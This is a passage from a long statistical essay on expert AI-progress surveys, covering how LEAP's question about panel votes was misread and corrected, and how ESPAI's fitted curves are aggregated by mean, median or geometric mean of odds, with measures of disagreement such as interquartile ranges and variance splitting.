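A predicted share equals the probability of the event only under special conditions, for instance when the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Then the share will be either 100% or 0%, and a person who thinks the event is 23% likely should answer 23%. With a divided panel, an answer of 23% fits very different beliefs:

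- Someone who expects 80% of votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% if it isn't, would have to put the chance of rapid progress at about 19%.
- With expected shares of 60% and 5%, the chance would be about 33%.
- Someone who expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid" even if progress is slower could think that rapid progress is impossible.

### What the respondents thought they were answering

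These calculations assume that people answered the question they were asked, and many probably did not. The question and its scenarios take up three and a half pages, and titotal noticed that nothing at the end reminded respondents what they had to predict. One superforecaster on the panel said in a forum comment that they had misread it.

The instructions made it easy for respondents to give their own probabilities instead of predicting the panel's vote. After being asked what other panellists would choose, respondents were asked to select "which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views". The written explanations that Murphy and colleagues quote are also about AI, not the panel. One expert doubted that the previous two and a half years justified expecting rapid progress, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". These explanations are weak evidence, since anyone predicting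 the vote would have to think about AI progress too, but they suggest that at least some respondents gave their own probabilities.

The original report was accidentally close to what experts believed if most respondents gave their own forecasts, but it was wrong if most predicted votes. Because the data don't distinguish the two groups, titotal seems right to conclude that the result will always need a caveat.

 

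### The institute's replies and its correction

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. *Introducing LEAP* has the same change, with 28% for the slow scenario. The new wording matches the question as asked, but it can't show how respondents understood the question.

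According to titotal, the team also defended asking about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of rapid progress. Votes can be counted, which lets the institute reward accuracy and compare groups over time. This is a good reason, though the scores will partly measure how well people know their colleagues.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that the panel's judgment is more useful than any one member's. A stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of how the others will vote. titotal answered that a single number can't separate a forecaster's opinion about AI from their opinion about the panel. A person who expects the panel to be right and a person who expects it to choose at random might both give "rapid" a 50% chance of winning the vote, while disagreeing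 completely about AI.

Karger also objected that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that. The question was one of 18, but it was among the few about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote it on its own.

titotal's remedy is to ask for each person's own probability of rapid progress first, then for the probability that "rapid" will be the most common vote, and then for the share who would pick it if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the questions about votes, and the direct question would show what people believe.

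Karger and colleagues used a clearer question in their survey on AI and the economy, which began in October 2025, before the criticism. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and told respondents to allow for disagreement among experts. The answers are real probabilities, but of a scenario winning the vote rather than of it happening. The institute's summary nevertheless reports that economists "assign a 14% chance" to the rapid scenario. Reporting Jonas's forecast this way would turn 10% into 18%.

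### Whether the slow scenario was too fast

Bouchard's original, separate objection was that respondents had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, which itself included a good deal, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard argued that this could pull their answers towards faster progress, and noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

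One of the report's authors, commenting personally, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had told the team that the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best match" condition.

The software part of the scenario now looks modest. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. But Bouchard's objection doesn't depend on whether the scenario comes true, because calling a set of abilities "slow" may itself influence people. Measuring that influence would require a comparison with differently worded scenarios, similar to ESPAI's wording experiments.

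### The AGI date as a forecast of agreement

In LEAP's AGI question, respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so the 80% is a probability, not a share of respondents. The date of about 2057 is for that agreement, and AGI itself could come earlier.

People who can't agree whether the slow scenario has already happened may also take years to agree that a system outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation. If respondents expected a three-year delay, their forecast for AGI itself would be about 2054. The panel could also declare AGI too early, after seeing an impressive system that fails the cost test. Some of the 20% chance of no agreement may come from futures where AGI exists but most panellists deny it.

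Respondents also had to imagine who would be voting. The institute has announced monthly LEAP surveys through 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a panel that lasts decades longer than planned. A survey could ask a random half of the panel when AGI will exist and the other half when the panel will agree that it does. Comparing the answers would show how much the vote changes the forecasts.

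## Combining individual answers into one group forecast

The 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes from drawing a curve for each of 1,714 people and then merging the curves. The type of curve has little effect on the result. The merging method has a large effect on the early and late parts of the forecast and a smaller one on the 50% year.

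### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the answers. If a respondent wrote "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10. They dropped incomplete answers, and in 2023 they replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

The researchers needed a whole curve for each respondent because one framing of the question produces years and the other produces probabilities, and years can't be averaged with probabilities. Each curve gives that respondent's probability for every year.

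For the curve, they used the gamma distribution. It gives the probability that the event has happened within t years as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Each person's curve has its own k, which sets its shape, and θ, which stretches it over more or fewer years. A computer adjusts k and θ until the curve fits the person's three points as closely as possible. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never happen. A respondent who holds that view gets a curve that rises extremely late.

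Two adjustable numbers, k and θ, are enough to match two points, but usually not three. The three answers from Ana, the invented respondent, happen to fit closely. She gave HLMI a 10% chance within 7 years, 50% within 22 and 90% within 52, and with k = 2 and θ = 13.1 the formula gives 10%, 50% and 91%. If she had instead put the 90% point 100 years away, her first two answers would already fix k and θ, and the curve would give 99.6% at 100 years. That leaves about a one in 240 chance that HLMI takes longer than a century, while her answer implies one in ten. A different k and θ would bring the curve closer to her last answer but move it away from at least one of the others.

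Adamczewski found many such misfits in the 2023 data. When the gamma curve could not match all three answers, it tended to fit two well and miss the third badly. In the examples he plotted, the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point, never at 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%.

He blames the way the organisers measured closeness. They minimised the sum of the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the curve's, which treats a miss of a given size as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Moving Ana's 90% to 99.6% therefore costs the same as moving a 50% to 59.6%. But the first change multiplies the odds by about 26, and the second by only about 1.5. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

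−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

where p is the person's probability and q is the curve's. This penalty grows steeply when q approaches 0% or 100% and p does not. It avoided the worst misfits, which by his informal estimate affected more than 15% of the curves.

He also tried other families of curve, including "flexible" ones he had developed himself, which pass exactly through all three points. None of this made much difference to the group forecast. The log loss hardly moved the averaged curve, and the flexible curves moved it only slightly more.

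Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, though he points out that most of the fits were acceptable. Another reason is probably that averaging uses percentage points, and a miss from 90% to 99.98% is only ten points, even if it is enormous in odds. If 15% of the curves were all ten points too high in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high. Near the middle of the HLMI forecast, that would shift the date by about a year.

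### Ways of merging the curves

ESPAI's second step is to average everyone's probabilities for each future year and read off where the resulting group curve reaches 50%.

Other methods start from the same individual curves. In three more invented answers about HLMI by 2050, Kira gives it a 1% chance, Leo 40% and Mina 90%. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that n people give for one year, and t₁ to tₙ are the years in which their curves reach one chosen probability.

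| Method | Formula | Result for 1%, 40% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 43.7% |
| Median of probabilities | The middle value of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | G / (1 + G), where G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and each o = p / (1 − p) | 28.2% |
| Median of years | The middle value of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | Gives a year for each probability |

The geometric mean of odds combines the forecasts as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Kira's odds are 1/99, Leo's are 2/3 and Mina's are 9. Their product is 0.0606, and its cube root, 0.393, is the geometric mean. Converting back to a probability gives 0.393 / 1.393, or 28.2%.

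Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, express this method and the ordinary mean with the same formula, which transforms each probability, averages the results and then undoes the transformation. The formula gives the ordinary mean if the probabilities are left as they are, and the geometric mean of odds if the transformation is the logarithm of the odds.

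The three methods give different results because they respond differently to Kira's forecast of 1%. If she says 0.1% instead, the mean falls from 43.7% to 43.4% and the median stays at 40%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 28.2% to 15.4%.

### Why extreme answers break two of the methods

Averaging the years gives a misleading group forecast when even a few people give very late ones. If five people put the 50% year at 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 5000, the mean is 2636, which is centuries from anyone's answer, while the median is 2045. Early answers can't offset very late ones because a forecast can be any distance in the future but no earlier than the present.

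In the 2023 data, people in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a median of 50 years until a 90% chance of HLMI, and 85% of their answers were 100 years or less, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Four answers of "never", each counted as 100,000,000 years, would be enough to produce that mean among the 875 people in that framing.

The mean of probabilities does not have this problem. A person whose curve rises only in the very distant future contributes 0% to the average for 2050, whether the organisers replaced "never" with a hundred thousand years or a hundred million. This is presumably why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number they chose.

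The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason, which is that a single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the result. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so if Kira says 0%, the group forecast is 0% whatever Leo and Mina think. A probability of 100% means infinite odds, so the group forecast becomes 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

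Answers of 0% or 100% are common in ESPAI. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance given for full automation of labor (FAOL) within 10 years was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave retail salespeople a 100% chance of being automatable within 50 years. The fitted curves add many more values so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those numbers. This rounding introduces a bias. Computers store numbers just above zero more precisely than numbers just below one, so a very high probability rounds to 100% sooner than an equally extreme low one rounds to 0%.

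One remedy is to set limits and move every answer beyond them to the nearest limit, which statisticians call winsorising. But the result then depends heavily on the limit. If Kira says 0% and the analyst raises it to 1%, the three-person forecast is 28.2%. Raising it to 0.1% gives 15.4%, and to 0.01% gives 7.8%. Adamczewski tried several limits on the ESPAI data and rejected the method for headline results because the choice is so subjective.

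His experiment shows how strongly the ordinary mean discounts confident answers. ESPAI's averaged curves look roughly like the geometric mean of odds with limits at about 10% and 90%. He considers that extreme, since it would be odd to ask people for their 10% and 90% years, as the survey does, and then distrust any probability beyond that range.

### Why the two medians agree

Taking the median probability for each year normally produces the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Suppose there are 101 respondents and the median probability for 2050 is at least 30%. Then at least 51 respondents give a probability of 30% or more by 2050, so their curves reach 30% in 2050 or earlier. The median year for reaching 30% is therefore also 2050 or earlier. The same reasoning works in reverse, and for any other year and probability.

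Adamczewski believed this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) had already shown that the two are equivalent "under certain conditions". The reasoning above works only if each curve keeps rising without jumps or flat stretches, because a curve that stays at 30% for a decade has no single year for 30%. It also requires an odd number of people, or a rule for picking one of the two middle answers when the number is even.

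When the number of respondents is even, the median is usually the average of the two middle answers, and averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging years. Ben and Clara's 50% years were 2030 and 2070, so the median of their years is 2050. The median of their probabilities, which for two people is the same as the mean, stays close to 50% from the mid-2030s to the early 2060s. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually almost identical, so the difference rarely matters unless there is a gap in the middle of the answers.

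The median curve therefore reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' 50% years. In the earlier example, where those years were 2030, 2040 and 2100, it reaches 50% in 2040, about three years before the averaged curve does.

The curve need not describe any one person, however. Whoever gives the middle probability for 2040 may not give the middle one for 2090.

### Where the mean and median curves cross

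Adamczewski plotted the mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations in the 2023 survey. In all six cases, the median curve started below the mean curve and then crossed it, so it gave later dates for lower probabilities and earlier dates for higher ones. The median curve was also steeper, with more of the probability concentrated in fewer years.

Suppose eight out of ten people give an event a 2% chance of happening by some early year, and the other two give it 60%. The mean is 13.6% and the median is 2%. For some late year, two of the people who said 2% say 30%, and the other eight people say 98%. The mean is now 84.4% and the median is 98%. In both years the two minority answers move the mean towards 50% but don't change the median.

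The early part of this pattern is visible in the raw answers, without any fitted curves. These are the 2023 results for people in the fixed-years framing:

| Event and date | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
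| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The survey questions stop before the mean and median lines cross, so the forecasts for later dates depend on fitted curves. For full automation of labor (FAOL), these curves put a large majority of respondents at very low probabilities in 2040 and 2060, and a few much higher. Around 2080 to 2100, the fitted probabilities cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2200 the median is above the mean, and by 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, while a sizeable minority with lower probabilities keeps the mean down.

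Adamczewski gives the following dates for the two published curves and for his preferred one, which merges the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight:

| Curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

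The FAOL year in the middle column is 2110, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, which Adamczewski quotes elsewhere in the same analysis. He doesn't explain the difference. He rewrote the analysis code from scratch, which could have changed the result slightly, and the averaged FAOL curve is so flat at that point that a shift of less than about three percentage points would move the year by six. The 2110 could also be a copying error, since it is the 80% year for HLMI in the row above.

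The last row differs from the others in three ways, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of using the median. But the other rows can be used to estimate roughly what the merged forecast would have been with the mean. In 2037, the averaged curves are at roughly 31% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL, so a merged mean would be about 20%, a level the merged median curve reaches 11 years later. In 2110, the averaged curves are at 80% and 50%, which average 65%, so a merged mean would reach 80% well after 2110, while the merged median curve reaches it in 2103. Since the fitted curves make little difference, most of these shifts must come from replacing the mean with the median.

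The choice of method can greatly change the dates for an early or late arrival, but it changes the 50% year much less. Drawing straight lines between the published points puts the merged mean at 50% in about 2080, though the actual year is probably a few years earlier because the true curves bend. The median gives 2073. Adamczewski also reports that when he kept the two events separate, his method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones.

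### The case for each method

The mean of probabilities keeps minority opinions in the forecast. If a fifth of respondents think FAOL will never happen, the mean curve can't rise above 80%, however sure the others are. The median curve could still approach 100% even if 49% of respondents thought so. The mean curve doesn't reach 80% for FAOL until 2843 because some respondents' curves are still low centuries from now. The mean also reflects minority forecasts of early arrival, which matter to anyone preparing for it. If 15% of respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance within five years and everyone else gave it 0%, the mean would be 13.5% and the median 0%.

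The mean also has a simple justification. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post, describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is the ordinary average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

More often, though, each expert knows something the others don't, and then the average of their forecasts can be too cautious. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin and both landed heads, it is 4/5. Both forecasters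 say 2/3 in either case, so you can't tell from their forecasts alone which combination is correct, and the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 2/3.

Forecasters often deal with this by extremizing, or pushing the combined probability away from 50%. How far to push depends on how much information the forecasters share. AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same systems, so ESPAI's respondents are probably more like the two people who saw the same flip than the two who saw different flips. Any amount of extremizing would leave the 50% year unchanged, because 50% is equally far from 0% and 100%. It would make the 20% year later and the 80% year earlier.

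The median's main advantage is that a few extreme answers can't move it far. A typing error that turns 50 years into 5,000, for example, has almost no effect. This is valuable in a survey that people complete in about 15 minutes. The organisers caught hundreds of logically impossible answers, and some respondents must have misread a question in ways that went undetected.

The theoretical argument for the median is harder to apply to ESPAI. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* showed that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. ESPAI's respondents share much of their information, so their forecasts aren't independent. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance also differed by 17 years between the two question framings, and the two groups can hardly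 both be well calibrated if a change of wording moves their answers that much. The median curve is steep because it leaves out minority views, so its steepness doesn't mean that the typical respondent is more certain.

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same result for years and probabilities, but he rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

The geometric mean of odds is the best choice if confident answers reflect real knowledge. Someone who says 0.1% claims to have about ten times as much evidence against an event, measured in odds, as someone who says 1%. The mean of probabilities almost erases this difference. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the group's odds too. For Kira, Leo and Mina, doubling raises the individual probabilities to 2%, 57% and 95%, and their mean to 51.3%.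 Doubling the odds of their original mean of 43.7% would give 60.8%, so the mean depends on whether the group combines its forecasts before or after accounting for the discovery.

All of this assumes that respondents mean what they write. In the comments on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, readers noticed that at least a quarter of the experts appeared to give automation a 100% chance by 2103, and took this as a sign of overconfidence. Some of that certainty may come from the curves fitted to the experts' answers, since a person who gives a 90% chance by 2045 can easily end up with a curve that rounds to 100% by 2103. But many respondents did enter 0% or 100%, and researchers can't check in a survey this large whether they meant "impossible" or just "very unlikely".

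The method is easier to apply to a small set of carefully prepared forecasts. David Atkinson tried it while adding a new forecast to a review of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch AI. He fitted a gamma curve to each forecast, as ESPAI does, and then took the geometric mean of odds. His combined forecast reached 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104. He said the results were similar to those from a slightly different way of combining the forecasts, but with somewhat higher probabilities in the near and distant future and lower ones in between.

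The geometric mean of odds has a good record on questions with known answers. It was more accurate than both the mean of probabilities and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. It also beat them, by a small margin, on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus comparison used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it avoided the answers of 0% and 100% that break the method in ESPAI. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of methods on three datasets of expert predictions. Most performed very similarly, and most did better than both the simple average and the median. The more successful methods generally gave more weight to experts who showed signs of good judgement, such as the quality of their reasoning or their willingness to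 change their minds. In two of the datasets, experts had discussed their estimates and then revised them. ESPAI has no second round, so its organisers could not calculate several of these weights. Weighting people by their past accuracy requires a record of earlier forecasts. All of these tests concerned single events, not whole curves over time, so they offer limited guidance on combining timelines.

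For ESPAI, the mean and the median are both defensible, and the better choice depends on what the reader wants to know. The mean is better for a government deciding whether to prepare for HLMI in the next decade, because it includes the researchers who expect HLMI soon. The median is better for learning what a typical researcher thinks. Using the geometric mean of odds would require either a survey without answers of 0% or 100%, or a good reason for choosing one limit over another for those answers.

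## Testing whether a median reflects agreement

Any set of answers has a median, whether or not the respondents agree. Suppose 51 people give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and 49 people give it 10%. The median is 90% and the mean is 50.8%. If two people change their answers from 90% to 10%, the median falls to 10%, while the mean falls only to 49.2%.

Opinion in this group has barely changed, but its median has fallen from 90% to 10%. If only one person had changed sides, the two middle answers would have been 10% and 90%, and the median would have been their average, 50%. The mean is more stable, but it doesn't describe anyone's view either, because everyone in the group is about 40 percentage points away from it.

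### The interquartile range

The quickest check for agreement is the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In the invented group, it runs from 10% to 90% both before and after the two people change sides, so it shows that the group is divided, which the median does not.

The spread of forecasts can change how we interpret a median. In the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert expected the US to have 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025. But Murphy and colleagues report an interquartile range from a 4% fall to a 5% rise, so about a quarter of the experts expected losses of 4% or more.

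For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Adamczewski calculated the range from respondents' fitted curves. In his combined forecast for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), the median probability by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents' probabilities runs from 1% to 60%. By 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

Some of that width comes from merging questions with different wording. The raw answers avoid this problem because everyone in each row of this table answered the same question in the same framing. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile contains 70% of the answers.

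| Question in 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Respondents disagreed widely even about a single, familiar occupation. When those given the fixed-years framing estimated the chance that retail salespeople would be automatable by 2043, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

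Researchers don't seem to think they disagree this much. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". These answers are hard to compare with the table, because respondents had to decide how many years count as a lot, and they may not know what the typical researcher thinks.

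The interquartile range can miss disagreement as well. If 80 out of 100 people put the 50% year at 2045 and the other 20 say that HLMI will never happen, the range starts and ends at 2045, and the group looks unanimous. The range also doesn't show how answers are spread between its ends. If one group's answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and another group is split in half between 25% and 75%, both groups have a median of 50% and an interquartile range from 25% to 75%. Yet many people in the first group are close to the median, while nobody in the second is.

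### Histograms for a fixed year

A histogram can distinguish those two groups. The analyst chooses a year, reads each respondent's probability for that year off the fitted curve, and counts how many respondents fall between 0% and 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on. If the histogram has two peaks with a gap between them, the median may lie in the gap, where there are few respondents.

Adamczewski's histograms for the 2023 survey show FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%, and he calls opinion "extremely polarised". The HLMI probabilities are widely spread, but he found no year with two strong peaks. A median for HLMI therefore falls within a broad range of views that respondents hold, whereas a median of, say, 40% for FAOL in 2100 would describe very few of them.

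The choice of year matters because a division can be visible in one year but not another. For example, respondents might split into two camps of equal size, each with a bell-curve forecast of when the event will arrive. The early camp's forecast centres on 2032 with a standard deviation of 3 years, so this camp sees about a two-thirds chance of the event arriving between 2029 and 2035. The late camp's forecast centres on 2070 with a standard deviation of 15 years, so its two-thirds range is 2055 to 2085.

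| By | Early camp | Late camp |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 2045 | Almost 100% | 5% |
| 2070 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 2100 | Almost 100% | 98% |

A histogram for 2045 would show two sharp peaks at opposite ends of the scale, while one for 2100 would show almost all respondents agreeing, even though nobody has changed their mind. This is why the FAOL clusters can appear in 2080 and 2100 but not in 2040, when most respondents still give a very low probability.

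A histogram of the probabilities that respondents give for a single year can have two peaks even when the respondents don't form two camps. Suppose nine people are each sure of the date to within a few years, and their 50% years (the years by which they think transformative AI is 50% likely) are 2040, 2050, 2060 and so on up to 2120. For 2080, four of them give almost 100%, four give almost 0%, and one gives 50%. The histogram has a peak at each end because each person is confident, although the nine dates are evenly spaced. To find out whether there are camps, the analyst also needs a histogram of the 50% years.

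The FAOL clusters could have arisen partly in this way. The curve fitting may also have sharpened them, since fitted curves sometimes come much closer to 0% or 100% than the respondent's own answers did. The wording of the question probably contributed too. At least 85% of the people in the fixed-years framing gave FAOL a chance of 60% or less by 2073, the last year they were asked about. Few of them can have reached nearly 100% by 2080, so most of the people in the high cluster for that year were probably in the fixed-probabilities framing. Separate histograms for the two framings would show how much polarisation remains among people who were asked the same question.

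### Splitting the variance

Neither the interquartile range nor a histogram compares disagreement with the uncertainty that each person feels. The law of total variance does. Pick a respondent at random and call that person I, then draw a year Y at random from their forecast. The variance of Y, which is the square of its standard deviation, splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

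E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "for a given respondent". E[Var(Y | I)] is the average of the respondents' own variances, which measures within-person uncertainty. Var(E[Y | I]) is the variance of the respondents' mean forecasts, which measures between-person disagreement.

For the two camps, the calculation takes three steps:

- The camps' own variances are 3² = 9 and 15² = 225, so within-person uncertainty is their average, 117.
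- The overall mean is 2051, and each camp's centre is 19 years away from it, so between-person disagreement is 19² = 361.
- The total variance is 117 + 361 = 478, and disagreement accounts for 361/478 of it, or about 76%.

Averaging the two camps' curves, as ESPAI does with its respondents' curves, gives a combined curve that reaches 50% in about 2038. That date is as many standard deviations after the early camp's centre as it is before the late camp's, which puts it at 2032 + 38 × 3/(3 + 15), or 2038.3. The early camp gives a 98% chance that the event will have happened by then, and the late camp gives 2%. Neither camp considers a date around 2038 likely. The early camp gives a 9% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2041, and the late camp gives 1.5%.

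The date is also sensitive to the size of each camp. The averaged curve would reach 50% in about 2036 if 55% of people belonged to the early camp, but in about 2050 if only 45% did. Moving one person in ten from the early camp to the other would therefore delay the date by about 14 years, even if neither camp changed its forecast.

If every respondent's forecast were instead centred on 2051 with a standard deviation of about 22 years, the overall mean and total variance would be the same, but all of the variance would come from uncertainty within each person's forecast. The median would stay at 2051 however many respondents dropped out.

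Disagreement can account for most of the total variance even when nearly everyone in a group agrees, because variance is very sensitive to extreme answers. If 99 people centre their forecasts on 2050 and one centres on 2550, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, disagreement makes up 96% of the variance. The distortion would be even greater with ESPAI's answers, since its organisers replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

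An analyst can avoid this by splitting the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether HLMI has arrived by 2050. If a person gives the event probability p, the variance of their forecast is p × (1 − p). In the group where 51 people say 0.9 and 49 say 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for everyone. The mean probability is 0.508, so the total variance is 0.508 × 0.492, or about 0.25. The remaining 0.16, or 64% of the total, comes from disagreement between people. One person who says "never" can't dominate this calculation, because no probability can go below zero.

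### How LEAP measured disagreement

Murphy and colleagues applied the law of total variance to LEAP's first three waves, in 2025. Across all questions where respondents could express their uncertainty, each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between people accounted for 51%.

On these questions, each respondent typically gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates for a quantity such as the share of work hours that AI will assist. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's estimates, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit at only one end. They pooled the curves by taking an average, weighted by the survey's weights for respondents, and split the variance of the pooled curve.

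Half of each respondent's probability lies below their lowest value or above their highest, where they gave no details and the fitted curve determines how it is spread. Variance depends heavily on those regions because it squares the distance from the mean. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable there. They pool the forecasts to keep all the variation in experts' views, which taking a median would remove, but they point out that pooling isn't necessarily the best way to make an accurate forecast.

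The researchers therefore also publish two ranges that need no fitted curves. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median of the experts' middle values was 18%, and the interquartile range, which measures disagreement, was 9% to 30%. The median of their low values was 9% and the median of their high values was 28%, which roughly indicates how unsure a typical expert was. The two ranges are almost equally wide, so the fitted curves' split of the variance, 53% uncertainty and 47% disagreement, is plausible. The pooled curve has a wider interquartile range, from 7.3% to 34.6%, because it combines both.

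A share of the variance doesn't show how large the disagreement is in absolute terms. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share due to uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. The standard deviation due to disagreement alone therefore grew from about 3 points to about 15. Experts could see roughly how much AI people were using in 2025 but had to rely much more on their own assumptions about 2030.

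The split also varies by question. Disagreement made up 59% of the variance for the share of new-drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, and 47% for the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars that year. None of the questions in these waves asked for the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so we can't assume the roughly even overall split applies to AI timelines.

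LEAP asked about AGI in 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives only medians for the dates. To judge whether experts agreed on 2050, a reader would also need the interquartile range of the years by which each expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

When the possible answers are categories, counting how many people consider each one the most likely can reveal agreement that average probabilities don't show. In the same wave, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to an impact comparable to electricity's. The average would be the same if everyone were 35% sure or if about a third were certain and the rest had ruled it out. Among the experts who had also answered in 2025, 53% considered this outcome the most likely, up from 38%. More of them now favoured the same outcome, even though they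 remained unsure on average.

### Disagreement about the pace of AI and about its consequences

People who expect different economic futures may disagree about how fast AI will advance or about what advanced AI will do to the economy. To separate these possibilities, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked respondents for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for their economic forecasts both overall and if progress is rapid. The researchers could then calculate each person's implied forecast if progress is slow or moderate.

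For economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the pace itself for only 0.3%. The pattern was similar for the other outcomes, though for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given pace reached 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about the pace was 0.2%.

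The economists disagreed about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This had little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them didn't expect rapid progress to change growth much. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 3.3% a year under rapid progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 15%, the same disagreement about pace would have affected their growth forecasts far more.

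The method probably understates disagreement about pace somewhat, because it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Economists disagreed much more about the probability of slow progress, with an interquartile range from 16.8% to 60%. If one economist forecasts lower growth than another because they expect slow rather than moderate progress, the method counts the difference as disagreement about consequences. But the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would move one or two points of the variance from consequences to pace, which isn't enough to reverse the result.

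Karger and colleagues discuss another limitation: respondents may have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combined intellectual work with robotics, and a respondent who imagined highly capable software but clumsy robots would forecast different growth from someone who imagined both advancing together. The written explanations suggest that most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in software than in robots. The researchers therefore think the problem had a limited effect.

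### Narrow confidence intervals

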